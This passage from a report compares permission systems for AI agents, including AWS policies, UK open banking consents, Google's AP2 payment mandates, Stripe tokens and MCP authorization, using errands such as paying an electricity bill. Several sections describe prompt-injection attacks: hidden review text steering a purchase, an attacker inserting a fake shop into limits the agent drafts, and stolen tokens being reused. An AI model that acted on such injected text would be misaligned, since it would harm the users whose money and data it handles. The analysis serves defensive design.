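The solver contributed little to these results, because the researchers had Progent approve every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The 1.0% therefore mostly reflects how well the model, GPT-4o, wrote policies. A policy written at the start and never changed already lowered the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%, and careful human review of the policies lowered it to zero. Only 6% of revisions were expansions, so review wouldn't take much work. The AgentDojo tests also allowed all non-sensitive read-only tools from the start, so they provide little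 evidence about whether Progent can keep an agent from reading more than it needs.

### Rules and facts

Critics of the policy approach reply that someone must still write the rule. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when writing them. If a model writes the policies instead, the person who approves them has to catch the mistakes. Greenlight has the same problem, because it can perfectly enforce a badly chosen rule. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, told consulting firms in December that customers "need your help" to put the new tools to use, according to Millward, but a household is unlikely to hire a consultant.

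Rules are also limited to the facts that the policy engine receives. In the Cedar example, the service has to supply the payee and the amount. On AWS, each service defines many of its own conditions. For example, the storage service lets a policy refer to the version of a file, but that condition works only there. EC2 has no condition for whether a server is responding, so a policy can't restrict restarts to servers that have crashed. A company could work around this by using a monitoring program to tag crashed servers and allowing restarts only on servers with that tag.

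Coarse scopes are therefore reasonable when the service itself checks the policy, as AWS does, because the check covers every route to the data. A proxy gives weaker protection, because its policy no longer applies if someone steals the broad token behind it or the agent finds another route to the service.

### The six questions

The task is again to restart a test server without touching production.

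1. Action: yes. A policy can allow restarting a server without allowing anyone to delete it or its disks.
2. Object: yes for the restart, which a policy can limit to one server. No for some other calls, such as the one that lists servers.
3. Arguments: partly. A policy can restrict the details that a service offers as conditions, such as the version of a stored file.
4. Duration and number of uses: yes for duration, through expiring credentials or a time condition. No for the number of uses, because an IAM policy can't count restarts.
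5. Conditions: yes, for facts such as the time, the network, a server's tags or whether the call came through an AWS-run agent server. A policy can't test whether the server has crashed.
6. Narrowing and passing on: yes, if the holder may assume a role. It can request a session with fewer permissions and give those credentials to a helper. The helper must not be able to assume the role itself, or it could get the full permissions back.

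## Bank accounts: consent with amounts, payees and dates

Open banking lets customers share their account data with other companies and have those companies make payments for them. In the UK, a customer can set a maximum amount, a payee and an end date in the permission, and the bank checks every payment against these limits. This comes close to what the electricity errand needs. Permissions to read an account are less precise. The UK scheme for paying bills this way launched only in June 2026.

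### Reading an account

The UK standard comes from Open Banking Limited, which the country's largest banks fund. Its *Account and Transaction API Profile* describes how another company gets a customer's account data. The company first registers a consent with the bank. The consent lists the permissions it wants, the period whose transactions it may see and, optionally, a date when access ends. The bank then asks the customer to log in, shows the consent and lets the customer pick the accounts. The customer has to accept or refuse the whole list of permissions.

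The standard has about twenty permissions for reading. These matter most for checking a bill:

| Permission | What it lets a program read |
|---|---|
| `ReadBalances` | Account balances |
| `ReadTransactionsCredits` | Money coming in |
| `ReadTransactionsDebits` | Money going out |
| `ReadTransactionsBasic` | Amounts, dates and references, but not who the other party was |
| `ReadTransactionsDetail` | The same, plus the other party and some further details |
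| `ReadDirectDebits` | Direct debits the customer has set up |

A request for transactions has to combine a direction (in, out or both) with a level of detail. If an agent needs to check whether the user paid November's electricity bill, the consent could cover only outgoing payments from one account between 1 and 30 November. Gmail, by contrast, has no scope that limits an agent to one month of email.

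The agent would still see every other payment the user made in November, perhaps to a pharmacy or a divorce lawyer, because no permission can be limited to a single payee. `ReadTransactionsDetail` can also include the account balance after each transaction, so a user who withholds `ReadBalances` may reveal the balance anyway. The basic level hides payees' names and the balance, and it's enough if the agent can recognize the electricity payment by its reference.

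Open Banking Limited stopped at this level of detail partly to help customers. Its *Permissions & Data Clusters for AIS journeys* (2026) explains that customers understood requests better when related permissions appeared together under a plain description. The bank and the other company must therefore both use headings such as "Your Account Transactions", which the customer can open to see the individual permissions. The headings change only what appears on the screen. Grouping permissions this way is a sensible answer to Saltzer and Schroeder's worry that people make mistakes when a permission system is hard to use.

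### Payments under a standing consent

A variable recurring payment (VRP) is one of a series of payments that a company makes under a single long-lasting consent, and the amount can differ each time. The regulator must authorize the company to start payments from other people's accounts, so anyone who builds a bill-paying agent needs that authorization or has to work through a payment company that has it.

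All these payments use the same OAuth scope, `payments`. Open Banking Limited's *Variable Recurring Payments API Profile* calls OAuth scopes "coarse-grained" and puts the detailed limits in the consent. The payment company sends the bank the proposed limits, and the bank returns an identifier for the consent. The customer then logs in at the bank, reviews the limits and approves them. Every later payment request must include the identifier, so the bank knows which limits apply.

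Open Banking Limited's *Domestic VRP consents* lists what these limits, called control parameters, can contain:

- a maximum for each payment, which is compulsory
- at least one maximum for all payments in a day, week, fortnight, month, half-year or year
- optional start and end dates, which count whole days and ignore the time
- the type of payment, such as moving money between the customer's own accounts
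- whether the customer has to be present (by default, the customer is absent).

The consent can also fix the payee's account and the payment reference. Open Banking Limited's *Domestic VRPS* requires the bank to refuse any payment that would break one of the control parameters, and to name that parameter. The rules make the payment company responsible for keeping the payee and reference the same as in the consent, but the bank can check this too because it has both the consent and the payment request.

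Nobody can raise a limit after the customer consents to it. A bank may let a payment company update the format of an old consent when a new version of the standard comes out, but it must reject any update that changes an amount or a date. If a prompt injection causes an agent to seek a higher limit, the agent can only ask for a new consent, which the bank shows to the customer.

The access token lasts as long as the consent. Long-lived tokens were misused in the Context AI and PocketOS incidents, but a thief who had only this token couldn't use it, because a payment company also has to prove its identity to the bank and sign each payment request.

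A customer might not expect the consent to let the payment company ask the bank whether the account holds enough money for a given amount. The bank answers yes or no, and this check is meant to avoid failed payments without revealing the balance. But a program that asked about different amounts could find any balance under £10,000 to the penny in about twenty questions, unless the bank restricted the number or size of the requests.

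### The electricity bill as a consent

To let an agent pay an electricity bill of under 120 pounds, the user could approve this consent on 7 December 2026:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Pay from | The household account |
| Pay to | The electricity company's account |
| Reference | The user's customer number |
| Maximum per payment | £119.99 |
| Maximum per month, counted from the day of consent | £119.99 |
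| Valid | 7 to 31 December 2026 |
| Customer present | Not required |

The consent expires before its first month is over, so the monthly maximum also limits the total. The agent can spend at most £119.99, however many payments it makes. It can't send the money to a stranger. The fixed reference also prevents a thief who is a customer of the same electricity company from tricking the agent into paying the thief's bill.

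A monthly limit can be counted from the day of consent or by calendar month, and it is easy to choose the wrong one. With calendar months, the bank reduces the first month's limit in proportion to the days left. If consent began on 7 December, 25 of the month's 31 days would remain, so a £120 limit would fall to £96.77 and the bank would refuse to pay a £110 bill.

Even with the right settings, the consent allows several things the user didn't ask for:

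- The agent can overpay a bill that it misreads, or pay £119.99 when the company hasn't issued a bill at all.
- It can pay a £61 bill correctly and then pay another £58.99, because the UK limits cap the total amount but not the number of payments.
- It can pay £119.99 toward a bill for £150, which the user wanted to look at first.

In every case the money goes to the user's own electricity account, where it would probably show up as credit. The payment company could also make the consent single-use by deleting it after the first payment, although the bank wouldn't enforce that.

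The electricity company could remove most of these errors by supplying the amount itself. Open Banking Limited's *cVRP Rulebook* (2025), a draft for commercial payments of this kind, mostly assumes this arrangement, in which a business invites customers to set up a consent and then collects what they owe. A £61 bill would then produce a £61 payment, and the bank would refuse a request for £150. The agent would do little except help the user set the limits. For a regular bill from a single company, this is probably safer than having a language model read the bill.

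The draft rulebook also requires that customers get at least 48 hours' notice before most regular payments that vary in amount. The notice must include the date, the amount, the payee and how to cancel. Like Railway's delay on deletions, the notice gives the user time to catch a mistake, but here the user can act before any money moves.

A precise format doesn't guarantee a tight limit. In Modulr's *Sandbox*, a test environment from a payment company, a sample consent lets a fictional energy supplier take up to £100 per payment and £200 per week from July 2026 to October 2027, or £12,400 over 62 weeks. To prevent this, the draft rulebook in effect makes least privilege a contractual duty by requiring limits to be proportionate to the expected payments. A bank can report a payment company that sets its limits too high.

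### Approving an exact amount and payee

European law has a separate safeguard for online payments. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive of 2015, a bank normally has to check a customer's identity in two independent ways, such as a phone and a fingerprint, which is called strong customer authentication. For an online payment, the check must also be tied to a specific amount and payee. The customer sees both before approving, and changing either invalidates the approval. The UK kept this rule when it left the EU.

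The rule suits an agent that prepares payments for a user to approve. The agent fills in £61 for the electricity company, the user's banking app shows those details, and the user confirms with a fingerprint. If a prompt injection had changed the payee, the app would show the new payee's name, and the agent couldn't change the payment after the user approved it. This works only if the user reads the screen and the agent can't access whatever the user approves with. An agent that controls the browser and reads the user's text messages might be able to enter the bank's security code itself.

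An agent that pays while the user is asleep needs an exemption. One exemption covers a series of payments of the same amount to the same payee, which works for rent but not for electricity. For variable payments, the UK standard has two approaches:

- In Open Banking Limited's *VRP Payments with SCA exemption* (2026), the customer authenticates once, when approving the consent. Later payments within its limits go through without the customer.
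- In Open Banking Limited's *VRP Payments with delegated SCA* (2026), the payment company authenticates the customer for every payment, and the consent can have looser limits.

If the bank and the payment company have a suitable contract, a commercial consent can even leave the payee and limits unspecified until the time of payment. The customer can therefore either set narrow limits in advance, which an agent working alone needs, or approve each payment. Without narrow limits or approval of each payment, the customer would be relying entirely on the payment company.

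### Structured requests in OAuth

The UK put its limits in a separate consent because OAuth had no standard way to express them. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth published in May 2023 as RFC 9396, provides one. A program sends a structured list called `authorization_details`, either with its scopes or in place of them. A request for the electricity errand could look like this:

```json
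[{
  "type": "household_bill",
  "actions": ["pay"],
  "payee": {"sortCode": "000000", "accountNumber": "12345678"},
  "reference": "customer-4471",
  "maximumAmount": {"currency": "GBP", "amount": "119.99"},
  "maximumPayments": 1,
  "validTo": "2026-12-31"
}]
```

The extension defines `type` and a few common fields, such as `actions`. The bank defines its own types and each type's other fields. It must reject a request whose type it doesn't know or whose fields don't fit the type. If the user approves, the bank issues a token for the details in the request and tells the program what it has granted.

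The bank no longer needs a scope name for every supplier and amount, but it still has to write code to enforce the limits. Some researchers argue that agents need more than structured requests.

The United Arab Emirates has built its open banking system on the extension. Nebras' *Variable Periodic Schedule*, a guide for companies that connect to the system, uses `authorization_details` for payments whose amount varies up to a fixed maximum. In Nebras' *Account Permissions in a Payment Consent*, one request combines permission to read balances with payment limits and an expiry date, although the program must still list the coarse scopes `accounts` and `payments`. A draft standard from Open Finance UAE also limits the number of payments per period, which the UK's list of limits doesn't include. A limit of one would prevent the agent from making the extra £58.99 payment.

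Some commercial login software, such as Auth0's, can also process structured requests, but Gmail, Microsoft Graph and Railway still use lists of scope names. The UK has also kept its separate consents. Version 4.0.1 of its standard, dated April 2026 in Open Banking Limited's *Version control*, still states that there is no standard method for specifying and enforcing fine-grained scopes. The part about specifying them is out of date, because the 2023 extension provides a standard method.

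### Where customers can use these limits

At first, UK banks had to support variable payments only for "sweeping", which means moving money between a customer's own accounts. OBIE, which wrote the UK standard at the time, excluded payments for goods and services from the definition of sweeping. An agent could use sweeping to move spare money into a savings account, but not to pay for electricity.

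Paying companies this way required a commercial agreement. According to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA and PSR joint update on delivery*, 31 firms set up the UK Payments Initiative (UKPI) in 2025 to provide one. The scheme launched on 2 June 2026 with a finished rulebook, and began its wider rollout after tests with live payments. A&O Shearman's *UKPI launches new payments scheme* reports that it initially covers government, utilities, charities and financial services. It can therefore be used for electricity bills if the user's bank and the electricity company's payment provider both take part.

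Online shopping is due to follow later. The *Prioritisation Statement* from the FCA and PSR, the UK's financial and payments regulators, cites an estimate that after five years the first group of uses will account for only about 1.2% of the recurring payments such a scheme could handle, rising to 3.4% after ten. The FCA promised in *Open banking takes next step forward with launch of UK Payments Initiative* to consult on long-term rules by the end of 2026, subject to legislation giving it the powers. It has also published a plan for extending data sharing to more financial products. Until sharing is extended, an agent that needs to see a pension may have no comparable permission to request.

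In the EU, the 2015 directive requires banks to open payment accounts to licensed companies, for both data and payments. In June 2023, the European Commission proposed replacing it with a new directive and a Payment Services Regulation. The proposal would require banks to give customers a dashboard for viewing and withdrawing the permissions they have granted. The European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement in November 2025, but the new rules have a long transition period, so the old ones still govern an agent's access. EU law doesn't require banks to offer consents with monthly limits like the UK's.

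The United States has concentrated on data. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives consumers a right to their financial records, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a detailed rule to implement it in October 2024. Under the rule, companies could collect only the data reasonably necessary for the service the customer had asked for, and would need a new authorization every year. Banks had to share the account details an app needs to set up a payment, but didn't have to make payments at the app's request. The app would have to set up the payment by other means, and the account details come with no maximum amount or fixed payee.

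Banks challenged the rule in court, and in 2025 the bureau began to reconsider it. In October 2025, a federal court in Kentucky blocked the bureau from enforcing the rule while it was being reconsidered. American customers therefore depend largely on each bank's agreements with the companies that collect financial data.

If a bank offers no suitable interface, an app can ask for the customer's password, log in as the customer and copy the data from the screen. This is called screen scraping, and it has all the problems Hardt listed for shared passwords. Letting an agent operate a browser in which the user has logged in to the bank is a new version of screen scraping. The agent can see whatever the user can see, and only the bank's authentication of individual payments limits what it can do with the money.

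### Why banks check more than mail providers

Limits are easier to define for payments because each payment has an amount, a payee and a date that a computer can compare with a limit. Deciding which emails concern a tax return is much harder. Even within the UK standard, payments can have a fixed payee but permissions to read transactions can't.

Simplicity can't be the whole explanation, though. Checking an email's recipient against an approved list is no harder than checking a payee's account number, yet Gmail's scopes don't let users restrict sending to approved recipients.

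Banks were under more pressure to build these controls. *The Open Banking Standard*, an early report on how UK banks could share data, predicted that EU legislation would force them to open up both data and payments. OBIE began work on variable payments under an order from the UK's competition authority, and it expected that only sweeping might become compulsory. Sweeping later accounted for much of the growth in these payments. For commercial payments, which weren't compulsory, the industry had to agree on a fee that payment companies pay the bank for each transaction. Regulation seems to have been the main reason banks built the interface, and the fee gives them a reason to extend it.

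Liability also gives banks a reason to want precise limits. Banks generally have to refund payments that the customer didn't authorize, so they need a record of exactly what the customer authorized. Mail providers have no comparable liability when an app leaks an email. Under the draft rulebook, a customer can dispute a payment that exceeded the agreed limits, and has up to 13 months to claim a refund for an unauthorized or incorrect one. A payment that an agent makes by mistake but within the limits is a harder case, because the customer approved those limits.

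Existing interfaces from Google or Microsoft could support some of the same controls, such as a list of approved recipients or a daily message limit. Card networks are developing their own limits for purchases by agents.

### The six questions

The task is to pay an electricity bill if it is under 120 pounds.

1. Action: yes. Paying and reading transactions are separate permissions in the UK. A payment consent also lets the payment company check whether the account has enough money.
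2. Object: yes for a single bank account. For reading, the customer can also limit access by date and by incoming or outgoing payments, but not by payee.
3. Arguments: yes. A consent can fix the payee, the reference and the maximum amount. The bank can't check that the amount matches the bill.
4. Duration and number of uses: yes for duration, in whole days. The UK standard limits the total amount in a period but not the number of payments.
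5. Conditions: few. A consent can specify whether the customer has to be present, but not that the company must have issued a bill. Accounts that need several people to approve a payment can't use variable recurring payments at all.
6. Narrowing and passing on: no. An agent can't turn a £119.99 consent into a £50 one for a helper. The customer can approve several consents for the same account, so each agent can have its own limit.

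## Card payments: signed limits on what an agent may buy

Bank consents can limit how much an agent pays, to whom and until when, but not what it buys. Technology and payment companies are designing permissions that can also limit what a shopping agent buys. The most detailed design is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025. More than 60 firms supported the launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. In April 2026, Google released version 0.2, which added purchases that an agent makes while the user is away. It also donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, where work on the standard continues.

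### Buying with the user present

AP2 uses mandates, which are digitally signed documents. Any change to a signed document invalidates the signature, so an agent can carry a mandate from one company to another but can't alter it. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop. The payment mandate covers the money and goes to the payment companies. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out roughly these steps:

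1. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs the final checkout with its items and prices.
2. The agent chooses a card from the user's wallet provider and drafts both mandates. Each contains a hash of the signed checkout (a short code computed from its contents), so neither mandate works for a different cart.
3. An approval screen shows the user the details. The user confirms, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the software behind the screen signs both mandates. No language model may run this screen.
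4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the wallet provider, which checks it and issues a payment token. If the card network takes part at this stage, it has to check the mandate too.
5. The agent gives the shop the token and the checkout mandate. The shop checks that the mandate matches the cart it signed, and its payment processor checks that the token is for that cart.
6. The shop and the processor send back signed receipts.

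The bank that issued the card still approves or declines the payment, and can ask the user for further proof of identity.

In step 3, AP2 lets either the user or the company that provides the agent sign. The user signs with a digital credential from an outside issuer. The company signs with its own key after the user approves, so the shop has to trust that company.

According to AP2's specification, an ordinary checkout page often works just as well as a mandate when the user is there to approve the final cart, so mandates matter more when the user has left.

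### Buying after the user has left

In this case the user signs "open" mandates, which contain limits instead of a finished cart. They also contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them. Later the agent fills a cart and the shop signs the checkout. The agent then signs "closed" mandates for that cart with its private key and presents both sets of mandates.

The shop checks the cart against the permitted shops and products. The wallet provider, and the card network if it takes part, check the payment limits. Ordinary code has to do this checking, even at a company that otherwise uses a language model. If a company doesn't recognize a type of limit, it must treat that limit as violated. A shop can also require the user to come back and approve the final cart.

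AP2 is less strict about reuse. An agent with an open mandate for one pair of shoes shouldn't use it to buy a second pair from another shop. The agent must not present the mandate again unless it has received a rejection, and AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* suggests having ordinary code control the agent's key. Payment companies may refuse overlapping purchases but don't have to. The one-purchase limit therefore depends partly on the agent's software, even though AP2 treats every agent as a possible attacker.

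### Running shoes, under 100 dollars, before Friday

Suppose that on Saturday, 5 December 2026, a user asks an agent to buy running shoes for under 100 dollars before Friday. These are simplified versions of the two open mandates, without the agent's key and the expiry time:

```json
[{
  "vct": "mandate.checkout.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    {"type": "checkout.allowed_merchants",
     "allowed": [{"id": "shop-1", "name": "Example Running Shop"}]},
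    {"type": "checkout.line_items",
     "items": [{
       "id": "shoes",
       "acceptable_items": [
         {"id": "road-9", "title": "Road shoe, size 9"},
         {"id": "trail-9", "title": "Trail shoe, size 9"}],
       "quantity": 1}]}
  ]
},
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    {"type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "USD", "max": 9999},
    {"type": "payment.allowed_payees",
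     "allowed": [{"id": "shop-1", "name": "Example Running Shop"}]},
    {"type": "payment.execution_date",
     "not_after": "2026-12-10T23:59:59Z"},
    {"type": "payment.reference",
     "conditional_transaction_id": "hash-of-checkout-mandate"}
  ]
}]
```

| What the user wants | What a machine can check | What needs interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Running shoes | Whether the product number is on the list | Which products count as running shoes |
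| Size 9 | The product number, if the shop numbers each size separately | Whether this brand's size 9 fits |
| Under 100 dollars | The total charge | Whether the user meant to include shipping |
| Before Friday | The payment date | Whether the user meant payment or delivery |
| A good pair | Nothing | Everything |

"Running shoes" is the hardest term because AP2 defines no limit for a category of goods. The agent has to turn the phrase into a list of product numbers for the user to approve. If the shop adds a better pair on Wednesday, the agent can't buy it without asking again. As with Google's file picker, the user can approve only things that already exist. In AP2's first version, the user approved a description that could include a size, color and maximum price, according to *Agents of Commerce*. That was more flexible, but a machine can't reliably decide whether a product fits a description.

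The price limit applies to the whole payment, so the wallet provider would refuse payment for a 95-dollar pair with 8 dollars of shipping. AP2's *Payment Mandate* is also inconsistent about units. It defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, but its example has a maximum of 100.50. A developer who followed the example and read the field as dollars would turn this user's limit of 9,999 cents into 9,999 dollars.

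The date limit covers only the payment. If the user needs the shoes for a race on Friday, the mandate still allows a pair that arrives the following Monday. AP2 lets companies define new limits, and one for delivery dates would be useful.

The price limit is in the payment mandate, which is meant for the payment companies, so it is harder for the shop to see that the user would pay $99.99 and raise its price to match.

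### Tokens for one seller

The payment company Stripe and OpenAI have a simpler scheme, the Agentic Commerce Protocol. It uses Stripe's shared payment tokens, which let a seller charge a customer without receiving the card number. The sample request in Stripe's *Create a SharedPaymentIssuedToken* specifies one seller, a currency, a maximum amount and an expiry time. A token for the shoe errand could name the shop, limit the charge to 99.99 dollars and expire on Thursday night, but it wouldn't stop the agent from buying a jacket there instead.

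These limits mainly protect the user from the seller, or from someone who steals the token. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* explains that the token refers to a payment method stored in the agent's Stripe account. The agent calls Stripe to create each token, and chooses the seller and amount. Anyone who controls that account could presumably create another token with a different seller and a higher maximum. The company behind the agent therefore has to keep the account's secret key away from the model and enforce the user's budget itself. AWS sessions have the same weakness if an agent can use the broad role behind them.

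Stripe introduced a wallet for agents, the Link Agent Wallet, in April 2026. Vaughn, of the news site Forkast, reports that users can set limits on the wallet's tokens. This is an improvement if the agent cannot change those limits.

### Visa and Mastercard

Visa and Mastercard issue tokens that agents can use at more than one shop. American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce* quotes a Stripe executive, Viraj Gupta, describing such a token as "scoped to the customer's intent" and usable at any seller that accepts agentic payments. The token is convenient for an agent that compares prices at twenty shops. The protection it gives the user depends on how precisely someone has translated that intent into limits a network can check.

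Mastercard has a separate framework, Verifiable Intent, for proving what a customer authorized. According to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*, it is needed because intent is clear when a person taps a card but much less clear when an agent acts on instructions from hours or days earlier. Mastercard contributed the framework to the FIDO Alliance, which announced this and Google's donation of AP2 on 28 April 2026, according to PPC Land.

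Budgets that cover several purchases are harder to enforce. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of an agent that may spend 300 dollars a month on groceries. The first three purchases fit the budget and the fourth exceeds it, although the card is still valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. The shop can't know the budget has been exceeded if the agent made the earlier purchases elsewhere. A UK bank can add up all the payments under a consent because it handles every one of them. AP2 has a budget limit too, but it works only if some company keeps a running total.

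EMVCo, a technical body owned by six card networks, including Visa and Mastercard, has proposed a shared record for this purpose. Its draft, published on 1 September (EMVCo, 2026), would let the companies involved in a payment look up and update what the customer had authorized. The public could comment until 30 September. Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question* points out that the draft creates no new requirements for subscription sellers.

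### What is in use at the end of 2026

Firms that supported AP2's launch do not necessarily accept payments through it. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) wanted to test AP2 version 0.2 for *Beyond the Mandate* but found no complete public deployment, so they built their own. Their paper is from August, and a complete public deployment may have appeared since. AP2's sample programs imitate payment companies and move no real money. Shops that use the Universal Commerce Protocol, a wider standard for online shopping, can add AP2's signatures, but these become compulsory only when both sides have agreed to use them, according to the protocol's *AP2 Mandates Extension* (2026).

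Google's shopping agent doesn't seem to depend on mandates. AP2's documentation describes Google's "agentic checkout" as a separate feature that buys directly on a store's website at the user's direction. Google expects AP2 to become critical "in the near future", when people delegate whole purchases to agents. If an agent fills in an ordinary checkout page, the store and the card network have no signed limits to check. The user then relies on the agent's software, any approval step it includes, and the card issuer's usual fraud checks.

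Stripe's tokens are further along. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported that Affirm and Klarna, which let shoppers pay in installments, both said in March 2026 that they were using them. But Stripe's documentation still labeled the feature a private preview in June, and Vaughn found no data on adoption. Visa released a new version of its agent wallet, Visa CLI, in November, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026), but public figures on purchases by agents are hard to find.

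The standards are also still multiplying. In September, Visa, Mastercard and Ant International were working to make their agent protocols compatible (McConvey, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, 2026). In October, Meta, Stripe, Shopify, Walmart and others were developing another standard for how personal agents deal with businesses (PYMNTS, *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses*, 2026). PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win. If so, the limits a user can set may vary from shop to shop.

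Many consumers are also wary of letting agents pay. In a survey cited in PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), 56% said they would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorize payments.

### What a mandate proves in a dispute

If the shop sends the wrong shoes, the signed checkout shows what the shop promised. If the user denies ordering any, the mandates show which limits the user approved and that the cart fell within them. This evidence is weaker when the agent's company signed for the user, because it shows only that the company vouched for the user's approval. If the agent chose a pair from the approved list that the user dislikes, the record supports the shop.

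When a customer disputes a purchase, the card network can compare the complaint with the signed checkout mandate, but the network's own rules, not AP2, determine who bears the loss. AP2 also doesn't specify how long companies must keep the records or how anyone retrieves them. The mandates don't record the conversation with the user or the web pages the agent read, so they can't show why the agent chose those shoes.

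### Manipulation before the signature

AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they rely on the limits to cap the damage. Hidden text in a product review might persuade the agent to buy the worse of the two pairs for 99.99 dollars. The payment would go through, but the same trick couldn't get the agent to spend 500 dollars or pay a different shop.

This protection works only if the limits are right when the user signs them, and the agent drafts those limits. An attacker who reaches the agent before it drafts them could get it to add a fake shop and a worthless product to the list. A user who skims the approval screen would then sign a valid mandate for the attacker's goods.

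Aviv and colleagues studied this kind of manipulation. Mandates protect a transaction after someone signs it, but they don't protect the product listings, tool results and messages that shaped it. The researchers identified 48 threats, rated eight of them as high-risk in at least one of five system designs, and demonstrated five attacks that together covered all eight. They ran the attacks on their own test system, so the results show what AP2 permits, but a commercial product with additional defenses might resist some of them.

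*Whispers of Wealth* (2026) had already criticized AP2's first version for controlling what an agent executes but not how it decides. Other researchers found ways to reuse that version's mandates, and version 0.2 added defenses against this. AP2 still doesn't control how an agent decides, as the title of the September paper *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) suggests. Misleading reviews fool people too, but one piece of hidden text might fool the same agent for every user. Some research systems try to check each action against the user's original request, which might catch a bad purchase that a list of limits allows.

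### The six questions

The task is to buy running shoes for under $100 before Friday. The AP2 answers are based on the version 0.2 specification, which most shoppers can't use yet.

1. Action: yes. A mandate authorizes a purchase and gives no other access to the user's accounts.
2. Object: yes for particular cards, shops and products in AP2. No for a category such as running shoes. A Stripe token can be limited to one seller but not to a product.
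3. Arguments: yes for the amount, payee and quantity. No for the delivery date or the quality of the goods.
4. Duration and number of uses: mostly yes. Mandates and Stripe's tokens expire, and AP2 can cap the number of payments, which the UK bank standard can't. Preventing a second use of a mandate for one purchase depends partly on the agent's software.
5. Conditions: a few. A maximum amount also works as an instruction to wait until the price drops. A shop can require the user to come back and approve the cart.
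6. Narrowing and passing on: barely. An agent can turn an open mandate into a closed one for a single cart, but version 0.2 doesn't cover passing a mandate to another agent. With Stripe, an agent's company can turn a stored card into a limited token for one seller.

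## The Model Context Protocol: how agents ask services for permission

Mandates and bank consents cover only payments. Many agents reach mail, files, code or databases through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. By July 2026, developers were downloading its software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). MCP gives agents a standard way to ask for permissions, including in the middle of a task, but it doesn't make an outside service's permissions more fine-grained.

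### Assistant, server and outside service

An MCP connection usually involves three programs. The assistant is the app the user talks to, and it runs the agent. The MCP server offers the agent a list of tools, such as "search mail" or "create draft". The outside service, such as Gmail, holds the user's account. When the agent calls a tool, the server turns the call into ordinary requests to the outside service. Some services run their own MCP servers, as Google does for Gmail, but other companies and individual developers run many others.

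A server can also run on the user's own computer. Local servers don't normally use MCP's authorization procedure. Instead, they read a token or password that the user has to add to the server's settings, so the agent gets whatever access that token or password allows. Authorization is optional even for remote servers.

### One authorization, step by step

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) contains the current rules, from the version dated 28 July 2026. If a user asks an agent to answer some mail through a remote server, the procedure goes like this:

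1. The assistant calls the server without a token. The server refuses with the error code 401 and tells the assistant where to find its login details. It should also name the scopes the call needs, such as `mail:read`.
2. The assistant finds the authorization server, which logs users in and issues tokens for this MCP server, and identifies itself there.
3. The assistant opens the user's browser with a request that contains the scopes and the address of the MCP server. The user logs in and agrees.
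4. The usual OAuth exchange gives the assistant a token, which it attaches to every call.

If the server names no scopes in step 1, the assistant requests every scope on the server's published list. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that assistants typically know too little about a service to choose among its scopes. It tells developers to keep the published list short. Listing every possible scope, which it counts as a common mistake, makes assistants request them all by default.

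If the agent reads the mail and then tries to save a draft without the required scope, the server should return a 403 error that names the missing scope, perhaps `drafts:write`. The agent then asks the user to approve a new token and tries again. The required scope can depend on the details of the call, so the server could require one scope for writing to a colleague and another for writing to a stranger. The server can also request related scopes together, which the security guide recommends because it reduces the number of prompts the user sees.

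The new request should include all the scopes the agent asked for earlier, so that it doesn't lose permissions it still needs. The agent therefore accumulates permissions as it works, and the specification doesn't describe a step for giving up scopes it no longer needs.

### A token for one server

The address in step 3 ties the token to one MCP server. If a malicious weather server steals a token for the mail server, it can't use it to log in to a calendar server, because every server must reject tokens meant for another. This protection depends on the authorization server recording the address in the token, which not all authorization servers support. The weather server could still use the stolen token at the mail server.

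An MCP server also must not forward the assistant's token to the outside service. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires it to use a separate token issued by that service's authorization server. A Gmail connection can therefore involve two tokens, one that lets the assistant call the MCP server and another that lets the server act on the user's Gmail account.

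MCP gained these rules in stages. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the table's source for the first four versions, and Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) is its source for the latest.

| Version | Main rules on authorization |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No required authentication for remote servers |
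| March 2025 | OAuth becomes the framework for remote servers |
| June 2025 | Tokens tied to one server, and a standard way to find the right authorization server |
| November 2025 | Assistants preferably identify themselves with a document on the web instead of registering at each authorization server |
| July 2026 | Assistants must check which authorization server sent a reply, if the reply names one, and keep their credentials for each one separate |

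The July 2026 version also clarified that assistants should keep their earlier scopes when they ask for more, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees MCP. Most of the other changes make tokens harder to steal or misuse.

### Narrowing at the server

An MCP server can offer tools that are much narrower than the outside service's permissions. For the accountant errand, a developer could write a server with two tools, one that returns this week's messages from the accountant and one that saves a draft reply. No Gmail scope is that precise. The tokens behind the two tools would differ greatly:

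| Who holds the token | What the token allows |
|---|---|
| The assistant | Calling the two tools |
| The MCP server | Reading the whole mailbox, managing drafts and sending mail |

Ordinary code enforces the limit, and the agent never receives the Gmail token, so a prompt injection can't make the agent read the doctor's letters. This protection holds only if the agent has no other route to the mailbox, such as a browser in which the user is logged in. The approach works today without any change by Google.

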